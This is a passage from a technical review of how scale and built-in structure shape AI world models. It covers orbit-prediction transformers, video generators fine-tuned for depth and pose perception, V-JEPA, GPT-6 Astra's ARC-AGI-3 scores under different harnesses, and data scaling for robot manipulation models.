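The most direct evidence on orbits comes from Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the same transformer of about 109 million parameters and still trained it to predict the next token, but also trained it to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This cut the squared error of its predicted orbits from 0.86 to 0.14, averaged over five training runs. Training it to report a quantity that does not stay constant raised the average error to 2.02, so extra labels alone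 do not explain the gain.

Christou and colleagues also described each planet's position relative to its star and trained the model to predict how its internal features for that planet would change. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the agreement between predicted and true force directions rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random directions would give. This corresponds to an error of about 57° instead of 70°, which is still far from Newton's law. The result comes from a single pretraining run on 100,000 orbits, a hundredth of Vafa's number, and the team has not shown whether the advantage would hold at the larger scale.

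## Video generators retrained to report what is in a scene

The orbit transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, but it got forces wrong when researchers fine-tuned it on a few force labels. A similar experiment on video generators has gone much better. After researchers fine-tune a pretrained video generator on a fairly small set of labels, it can estimate the distance to each surface in a new video, the outline of an object, or the position of a person's limbs. A kitchen robot needs estimates like these to pick up a mug.

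Sminchisescu (2026), who worked on the main experiments at Google DeepMind, makes the broadest argument for this approach in his position paper *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*. He writes that "scaling remains central" but asks whether larger models and more data also make a model's account of the scene more coherent. He thinks perception needs a lasting record of the scene that other software can query, which today's systems lack.

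### What a lasting record would have to do

Existing systems name objects, trace outlines and write captions, but they produce these outputs separately. A fluent caption may reflect what usually appears in such scenes more than what the camera recorded. Recognising a door does not establish whether it swings or slides, or whether something is blocking it. Sminchisescu calls the missing record a world state and sets out what it has to do. In a kitchen, his criteria would mean roughly the following:

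- If somebody stands in front of the mug, the mug stays in the record.
- Two questions about the blue mug, asked a minute apart, reach the same entry.
- The outputs agree with one another, so the mug's outline matches the edge in the depth map.
- A clink and the sight of the mug touching the sink both count as evidence of one event.
- New evidence changes the record. If the "mug" turns out to be a jar, the old entry gets corrected.
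- The record includes uncertainty and rival explanations, and the system can decline to answer.

These criteria describe how a model should behave and leave its design open. The state could be spread across many parts of a network, so Sminchisescu isn't asking for the hand-built objects that Sutton would leave out. He hopes much of the structure will emerge from pretraining, and offers four hypotheses about how.

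He proposes that a network learning to generate video also learns about depth, motion and object boundaries because they help it produce believable frames, and that fine-tuning can then extract this knowledge. He also expects a network to learn from video what counts as one object, since an object's parts move together and its sounds coincide with its movements. Knowledge of how joints bend and surfaces persist should carry over from people to animals, tools and robots. Training one model on several related outputs should organise its internal representation, and disagreement between those outputs should be a sign of mistakes.

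He also says it would count against these hypotheses if pretraining on video generation did no better than other pretraining, if the transfer to new categories disappeared in controlled tests, or if joint training raised scores without making the outputs more consistent.

### How a generator becomes a perception model

The main system is GenCeption, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*. It starts from Wan 2.1, an open-weights generator that turns text into video. Wan's encoder compresses 81 frames into a grid of 32,760 tokens. Like Kang's generators, Wan is a diffusion model. Its transformer takes about 50 passes to remove the noise, working in this compressed form, and a decoder turns the result into frames. During pretraining, the transformer learned to predict

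v = ε − x₀

where x₀ is the clean compressed video and ε is the noise.

To use a video generator for perception, Wang and colleagues replace the noise input with a real video, set the noise level to zero, run a single pass and reverse the sign of the output. The reversed output, x₀ − ε, is fairly close to a compressed video, which speeds up training. They then fine-tune the network to produce the video's depth map instead. A text prompt specifies which output to produce.

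The decoder can only make colour pictures, so GenCeption represents depth as a grey picture whose brightness is

d′ = clip(α log(d + 1), 0, 1)

Here d is the distance divided by the median distance in the video, and clip limits values to the range from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5, a counter at the median distance gets a brightness of 0.35 and a wall four times as far away gets 0.80. Everything beyond about 6.4 times the median is pure white. The formula uses most of the brightness range for nearby things, and the designers set that balance through α. Surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, fit into the three colour channels. Joint positions are not an image, so the team added one new token per frame and a small network that converts it into coordinates.

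The labels are mostly synthetic. The team animated 800 digital people with 200 recorded motions and rendered them against varied backgrounds. The rendering software computes the exact distance to every pixel, so nobody has to label the videos by hand. GenCeption used 7,500 of these videos, plus a few public datasets. Its predecessor *THFM* (Wang, Zanfir and colleagues, 2026), built for analysing people, used 20,000. GenCeption used real labelled video only to learn to outline an object from a description.

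Sminchisescu describes three places where developers can apply the loss:

- In the compressed space, they compare the network's output with a compressed version of the label. This is cheap and leaves the encoder and decoder alone, but a compressor trained on ordinary video may blur sharp boundaries or distort distances.
- In pixel space, they decode the output first and compare the pictures.
- For outputs such as joint positions, they add a small decoder and compare the coordinates directly.

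On videos of people, THFM's error on surface normals was 12.3° with the loss in the compressed space. A second training stage with the loss in pixel space reduced the error to 11.0°, below the 12.1° of Sapiens, a specialist model with two billion parameters. The second stage needed much more memory, so the team had to cut the number of videos per step from 64 to 16. GenCeption skipped this stage, and a version trained only on normals also reached 11.0°. Pixel-space loss may therefore matter less than THFM's comparison suggests, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

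### Pretraining, model size and varied labels

When Wang and colleagues started the GenCeption transformer from random parameters, it learned almost nothing from the labels. It performed better as they copied over more of the pretrained layers. Pretraining was essential with so few labelled videos.

The team also fine-tuned other pretrained video networks on the same labels. VideoMAE V2 had learned to fill in the hidden parts of a video. V-JEPA, introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), had learned to predict another network's features for the hidden parts. The errors below are fractions of the true distance, averaged over three tests: an animated film, driving footage, and indoor and outdoor scenes.

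| Model or starting network | Parameters | Labelled videos | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 7,500 | 28.1% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.6 billion | 7,500 | 17.5% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 7,500 | 15.4% |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 7,500 | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 7,500 | 9.3% |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 8,080 | 9.4% |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 8,080 | 7.1% |
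| VGGT-Ω, a specialist | 1 billion | about 3 million | 6.7% |

The larger generator, with nearly eleven times the parameters, cut the error by about a quarter. Adding about 580 videos from three other synthetic collections, one of them simulated driving, cut it by almost as much. The first 7,500 videos all centred on people, so the extra ones mainly added variety. Varied data also helped more than its volume would suggest in Kang's experiments with simulated balls and Kim's with Atari games.

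Wang and colleagues stress how little labelled data GenCeption needs. VGGT-Ω trained on about 600 million labelled frames, nearly 500 times as many. That comparison leaves out the generator's pretraining, and Sminchisescu says systems such as Wan are pretrained on billions of images and videos. VGGT-Ω also started from a pretrained model, the DINOv3 encoder, and it reached a slightly lower error with a fourteenth of the large generator's parameters. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining can replace a great many labels, but weaker evidence that the pretraining has to be video generation.

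Wang and colleagues suggest that video generators outperform V-JEPA and VideoMAE because of their generative objective, not just their data or model size.

Their table cannot show this, because the V-JEPA model had half the parameters of even the small generator and had trained on about two million videos. Sminchisescu is more careful, saying that isolating the objective's contribution would take comparisons at similar data and computation. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares the same three model families and matches V-JEPA and VideoMAE for size, but their training data still differ, so it does not attribute the differences it finds to the objective alone. A decisive test would pretrain transformers of the same size on the same videos, changing only the objective.

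### From people to animals and driving scenes

The best-measured case of transfer is depth estimation in driving footage. The large GenCeption model, fine-tuned on the human-centred videos alone, had an error of 6.0%. Depth Anything 3, a specialist model trained on more than a million videos from at least 22 datasets, had an error of 5.9%. V-JEPA, fine-tuned on the same human-centred labels, had an error of 22.6%.

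The more striking claim is that a model trained on labels for people also works on animals and robots. THFM and GenCeption both produced plausible depth maps and outlines for animals, and both handled scenes with several people after training on videos of one person each. One GenCeption output shows a cat's whiskers, which are finer than any detail in the synthetic labels. But both papers show this transfer only in example images and don't measure accuracy on animals, so the controlled test that Sminchisescu asks for is still missing.

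The generator's training data probably also included animals, since a huge collection of video is bound to include many cats. CLIP's success on drawings had a similar explanation. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the network a new form of output for things already in its training data. That is still very useful to a robot developer, who could label one category instead of thousands. A harder test would use animals or tools that hardly ever appear in video.

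### Tasks that interfered with each other

If related outputs organise a model's internal representation, training on all of them together should help. Wang and colleagues compared large GenCeption models trained on one task each with a single model trained on several:

| Task | Measure | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, animated film | error, lower is better | 13.0% | 15.6% |
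| Depth, driving | error, lower is better | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Camera position | error, lower is better | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Surface normals, animated film | error, lower is better | 29.7° | 29.3° |
| Cutting a person out of a video | error, lower is better | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
| Outlining a described object | score, higher is better | 76.4 | 75.8 |

Training on the tasks together clearly helped with separating people from the background but hurt depth and camera position estimates on some tests. Adding joint positions did the most harm, severely degrading the joint position estimates and also making the picture-like outputs worse.

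In THFM, training on four picture-like tasks together reduced the error on surface normals from 13.0° to 12.3°, and the pixel-space stage reduced it to 11.0°. Adding two joint-position tasks raised it to 13.5°, above the original 13.0°, and increased the error in cutting out portraits almost tenfold. The error for depth on faces was 1.1% with one task, 1.6% with four and 2.3% with all six.

Wang and colleagues suspect the new tokens, which start untrained, disrupt the attention patterns the generator learned in pretraining. Coordinates are also a very different kind of output from pixels. They recommend changing the pretrained network as little as possible, or redesigning the pretraining. This is awkward for robotics, since a gripper needs coordinates. The explanation is still a guess, because the experiments didn't separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the loss or the mix of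 data.

Both papers also score each output separately, so they do not show whether a model's depth map agrees with its outlines. *VG3R* (2026), a later system built on a video generator, addresses the related problem of depth estimates that conflict between frames by penalising them in training. It also predicts depth and camera position together. *GenSight* (2026) uses one video network both to generate scenes and to report what is in them, and in its own tests had lower depth errors than GenCeption.

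### Prompting a generator without retraining it

Some of these abilities require no new labels. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a text instruction and examined the video it produced. To outline objects, for example, they asked Veo to turn each one a different flat colour while fading the background to green. They generated 18,384 videos for 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured.

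Veo 3 scored 0.77 on detecting edges, compared with 0.90 for a specialist model. Part of the gap arose because Veo 3 traced leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. On 50 easy pictures with one to three large objects, its outlines overlapped the true ones by 74%. It solved 78% of small mazes, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%. Both models did worse than chance on puzzles that required reflecting or rotating a shape.

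Most of these scores count the best of ten attempts. If every attempt at every maze had the same chance of success, a 14% chance would be enough to solve 78% of mazes within ten tries. A robot would need some way to tell which attempt was right. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. Asking for a white background instead of a green one lowered the overlap from 74% to 66%, and the choice of prompt changed the success rate on one symmetry task by 64 points. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, which probably solved some puzzles, such as the Sudokus, by itself, but Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a separate language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the image.

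They argue that their scores are a lower bound, since better prompts might reveal more ability. Newer generators have since replaced Veo 3. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 supports the case for scale if Veo 3 is mainly a larger model, but the comparison does not establish what changed between them.

GenCeption is less flexible but more accurate and faster. It handles only the tasks it was fine-tuned on, and it produces its output in one pass instead of 50. The large version still takes about ten seconds on one of Google's TPU chips to process 81 frames, or 3.4 seconds of video.

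### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta doubt that a model should learn to generate video at all. A generator has to produce every blade of grass in a field, although nobody could predict where each blade will be. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, train a network to predict features instead, so that it can ignore such details. The objective is to minimise

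‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The encoder E receives x, a video with patches removed. P predicts the features of the missing patches, given their positions Δ. The targets come from Ē, a running average of E that processes the complete video y. Training does not adjust Ē directly, which helps stop the two networks from settling on the same features for every video.

Assran and colleagues measured how much each kind of scaling raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos and images added 1.0 percentage point, and increasing the model's size from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5. Longer training added 0.8, and longer, sharper clips added 0.7, for a final accuracy of 88.2%. In another comparison, filtering a large YouTube collection to resemble a few chosen datasets added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in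 data. Three of those datasets were also among the six tests, so the filter probably made the training data more similar to the tests.

To plan robot movements, the team froze this encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the features will change after a given action. The robot picks the sequence of actions whose predicted features come closest to those of a goal image, carries out the first action and plans again. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the robot moved its gripper to within 4 cm of the target and could also pick up and place objects. It did this without producing a depth map, which suggests that some tasks do not need explicit outputs of the kind Sminchisescu wants.

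Features that leave out unpredictable detail may also leave out detail that a robot needs. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) finds that models of this family generally represent three-dimensional geometry less well than encoders that learn to match different views of a picture. The original objective scored only the hidden patches, so nothing directly required the features of a visible patch to describe that patch. V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 successor, also scores the visible patches. *Human-JEPA* (2026) points out that the targets for visible patches can drift during training, so it takes those targets from a frozen copy of the starting network. Gram anchoring in DINOv3 uses a similar principle. GenCeption's comparison used the 2024 V-JEPA, so it does not show how a video generator would compare with these newer versions.

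Sminchisescu replies that predicting features does not remove uncertainty, since a hidden object is just as uncertain in features as in pixels. Wan and Veo also do most of their computation in a compressed space, so the contrast between predicting features and predicting pixels is less sharp than it first appears. He adds that depth and outlines are themselves detailed pictures, and that a robot handling objects often needs that detail.

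### Invented details and missing memory

The learned prior that lets a model fill in the hidden half of a mug can also make it report a mug that isn't there. Sminchisescu warns that such priors may suppress things that are new, or impose familiar motion on an ambiguous scene. GenCeption's outputs include fine details, such as whiskers, that its training labels never contained. These could be real structure recovered from the video or plausible guesses, and only measured ground truth can show which. Video generators often get falling objects wrong, so their priors about motion deserve particular suspicion.

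Scaling laws for perception do not exist yet either. GenCeption provides two model sizes and two sets of labels. If its depth error followed a power law with no floor, the two sizes would imply an exponent of about 0.12, and halving the error would take roughly 400 times as many parameters. But two points cannot establish a power law, and the larger generator may also have had better pretraining.

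Memory is where these models fall furthest short of what Sminchisescu wants. THFM and GenCeption process one 81-frame clip at a time and carry nothing over to the next. If somebody puts a mug in a cupboard and the robot looks again a minute later, nothing in the model connects the two clips. Enlarging the generator would not by itself connect them. Longer clips would help for a while, but Sminchisescu distinguishes a longer input from memory, which also involves choosing what to keep, update and forget. He suggests testing memory by removing an object for longer and longer periods, adding distractions in between, then bringing it back with a changed appearance or viewed from another angle.

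## Unfamiliar games: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A robot that finds a stuck drawer has to experiment, notice what works and remember it the next time. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning in a much simpler world. It is a set of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026 by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. An agent has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it.

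The games rely only on knowledge that their designers consider basic to all people, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately out of distribution, so training on the public games gives developers limited help with them.

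The foundation's co-founder François Chollet set out the argument behind the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of general intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that has played millions of games of Go may play very well and still be slow to learn anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His first test, ARC-AGI-1, used coloured grids in which the solver had to infer a new rule from a handful of examples.

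ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 did so for less than six months. On ARC-AGI-1, a brute-force search over hand-written operations scored about 20% in 2020, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches scored below that until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition entry that year scored 24%. By mid-2026, leading models scored around 90% on it.

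Sceptics of scale can point to the slow progress on ARC-AGI-1. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, yet the foundation's paper reports that models trained only to predict text still did poorly on the test in March 2026. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle, either by training on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering. Reasoning at length uses more computation, as Sutton would expect, but it is also a change of method.

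The foundation also suspects that some of the later progress came from training on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, until new puzzles closely resemble those it has trained on.

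### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs. The score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a fairly efficient person took. Ten members of the public tried each game, and h comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level, such as the third-best of five. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The extra credit for beating people has a cap. Later levels count for more, so a player who fails only the last level of a five-level game can score at most 67%.

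Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as its developers will pay for without lowering its score.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

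### One model, two scores

When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that writes software, operates computers and does advanced mathematics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two main scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the 55 private games reserved for testing commercial models.

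The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It discards a model's private reasoning after each move, so the model has to rely on the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning between moves. When the history gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

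ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
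| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Keeping the reasoning made Astra better and cheaper, because it did not have to work out each game again on every move. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

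In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who didn't finish the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on the games they solved.

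### Rules that Astra wrote for itself

Astra's notes were compact and looked like algebra. In a game about extending and rotating coloured bars, it used one line to record the level, a hub's rotation and the lengths of the bars. It wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes listed the coordinates of the control for each operation, or recorded the turn number, the player's position and the direction it was facing.

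ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from outside researchers that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for the combat rules and another to model the patrols. A fourth compared predictions with what happened in the game. Together, they amounted to a world model of the game. The sequence models that predicted orbits without the law of gravity had no chance to write down a guess, act on it and correct it.

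Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found the notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Marcus (2026) adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust the ability is.

Astra's play supports Marcus's view that explicit rules are useful. But it counts against the stronger claim that designers have to supply the structure, because Astra chose its own symbols and changed them from game to game. A general-purpose model that invents a notation for an unfamiliar game fits Sutton's advice to build in methods that let a system discover things.

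Systems with more designed-in structure have done less well so far, though they are much cheaper. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a solver for ARC-AGI-2 that has no neural network. It searches for short programs using hand-written pattern matchers, and scored 13.3% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, although on a different set of puzzles.

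In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a hand-designed routine for learning a game, but the model still had to find the rules. He chose an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. His agents test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.6% on a competition leaderboard without any training on the test games. That is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, but the two scores may come from different games, and Frieder's agents could write and run code.

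Two facts limit what we can conclude from Astra's notes. ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra used the same shorthand in its near-perfect runs. The games also suit this kind of notation because every object sits at exact coordinates on a grid and follows fixed rules. A kitchen robot would first have to turn a blurry picture of a glass mug into something it could write down.

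### What produced the gain

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI's use of the higher score. A fairer comparison uses the standard harness, on which Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The new model gained about 55 percentage points with the harness fixed, and the adapter added another 37. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, and The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's contribution.

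The harness does not count as scale, because it changes nothing about the model or its training. OpenAI had already shown its effect on Sol in July, when keeping the private reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains and sells its models. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both points are reasonable, since a developer choosing a model for a robot would care about the higher score, while someone asking what the model can do by itself would care more about the lower one.

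At zero reasoning effort, the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve. Much of that gain probably came from a better record of the game so far. The standard harness drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters, and a model that can no longer see its early experiments may have to repeat them. Oddly, Astra did worse in the standard harness at low effort than at none. Perhaps with no private reasoning it put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

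Better memory does not help a model that can't work out the game. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

The 55 points that came from the model are harder to explain. OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without saying how much each contributed. The main text of the announcement doesn't give the parameter count or the amount of training data or computation. Astra may be much larger than Sol, or its reinforcement learning may have included more long tasks that reward exploration. It may also have trained on generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI states that the harness settings do not specifically target the test, but this statement doesn't cover the training data. To separate these explanations,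 OpenAI would have to run versions of Astra from before and after reinforcement learning in the same harness, and publish their sizes and training data.

### Later models and what a full score shows

Other developers caught up within weeks. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page with standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results.

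| Model | Month in 2026 | Score on the results page | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100% | 70.3% |

The four models are almost level on the results page but more than 30 points apart in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads. Smaller models still score poorly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on the games, despite scoring 78.1% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The gap between the two Claude models fits the case for scale, but ARC Prize's results page does not list the harness for each score, and Anthropic may also have trained the two models differently.

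Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a full score would not prove AGI. It notes that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

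Astra's result is nevertheless strong evidence that a general-purpose model can learn unfamiliar rules from very little experience, which a supporter of designed-in structure could reasonably have doubted before. But the games are easier than a kitchen in several ways. The model receives each frame as exact text, the game waits while it thinks, and many mistakes waste only a few moves. A robot can't undo dropping a glass mug, so tests in which Astra controls robots are better evidence about kitchens than its score on these games.

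## Robot models trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation

A robot can't learn by trial and error as easily as GPT-6 Astra did in the games, so most robot models start by imitating recordings of people. Until late 2025, there were too few recordings to test whether robots improve with scale as language models do, but several groups now have enough.

### Why robot data are scarce

To imitate a task, a model must be trained on recordings that pair camera images with the movement that came next. Training reduces the difference between the movement the model predicts and the recorded one. The web has plenty of text and pictures but hardly any recordings of this kind.

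In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings.

Most of those recordings came from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the position of every joint. The data suit the robot exactly because the robot made the movements. But every recording needs both a robot and an operator. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data.

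Goldberg doubts two sources of training data that are easier to obtain, online video and simulation. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

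People can also do the task themselves while wearing or holding the recording equipment. One such device is a hand-held gripper that tracks its own position, so a robot with a similar gripper can copy the movement. No robot has to be present, and the person can feel the object. Egocentric video needs only a head-mounted camera and software that estimates where the hands are. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 829 hours of tasks such as tying shoelaces, recorded by people wearing an Apple headset that tracked every finger joint. *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of manual work by about 14,000 workers. Developers then have to translate the movements of a human hand into movements of a robot's hand.

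Goldberg proposes selling robots that already do useful work, using conventional engineering where learning is unreliable, and collecting data while they operate. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years this way, all of it from sorting packages. He accepts Sutton's argument that general learning methods will win in the end, but thinks this could take a very long time.

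Some of the gap has since closed. By November 2025 the company Generalist had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would need about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. The comparison is rough, because reading time does not measure how much a model can learn from an hour of data. Goldberg was also counting recordings that include a robot's motor commands, whereas Generalist relies mostly on data from people wearing devices.

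### Whether video without touch can teach dexterity

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that more video may not help if video is the wrong kind of data. He cites an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, but fumbles and takes about four times as long when her fingertips are anaesthetised. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and a camera records none of what they sense.

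He also argues, in reply to Sutton, that learning from raw data succeeded in speech, images and text only because engineers had already found good ways to represent each of them. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, image networks used convolution, and language models cut text into tokens. Much of this came from technology for storing and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, and nobody has developed anything comparable for touch.

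The argument about convolution is weaker now that transformers with much less built-in structure perform as well as convolutional networks on images. The match experiment also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws, because the woman did light the match, though she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

Robots have also learned more from video than Brooks expected. In the same month, Goldberg said that no robot could change a light bulb. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot pretrained on egocentric video and then trained on the task screwed in a bulb in 55% of 20 attempts. Adding a stage of training on robot data between the two raised the success rate to 90%. This is still easier than changing a bulb in a stranger's house. Some developers have still taken up Brooks's point about touch. *Ego2Real* (2026), for example, trains two-handed robots on first-person demonstrations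 that include touch.

Fine work may be where scale gets expensive. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations a robot model needs on three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole. The fitted law was

log N = a + b / (P − c)

where N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the error that the task tolerates, and a, b and c are constants. Suppose c is zero, and a tolerance of 4 mm takes 100 demonstrations while 2 mm takes 1,000. A tolerance of 1 mm would then take 100,000. If kitchens follow a similar law, more data of the same kind will help least with the delicate tasks for which Brooks thinks touch is essential.

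### GEN-0: a power law and a minimum size

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained several sizes of the model and measured how well each predicted the next movement in a long task excluded from the training data. The model with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six and seven billion kept improving as training continued.

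Generalist calls this a phase transition, after which a model is large enough to absorb the data. The three model sizes tested place the threshold between one and six billion parameters, so the claim that a model needs about seven billion is more precise than the evidence supports. Pearce and colleagues found that models predicting a player's actions in one video game did best when they were quite small. GEN-0's recordings are much more varied, which may explain the difference.

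GEN-0's second result is a scaling law for fine-tuning. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them all on the same 16 sets of tasks, and fitted

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the remaining prediction error on a task, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. The company uses the formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences. But the formula has no floor, and people fold the same shirt in different ways, so the curve must flatten somewhere.

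Models with lower prediction error also performed better on robots. In blind comparisons, models with more pretraining succeeded more often after training on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from models pretrained on the full dataset and then trained on more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist also compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Prediction error on dexterous tasks differed by only about 5% between the best and worst datasets. Combining two kinds of data from one supplier produced a higher error than using either kind alone. This supports the view that developers have to choose their data carefully, even though more data usually helps.

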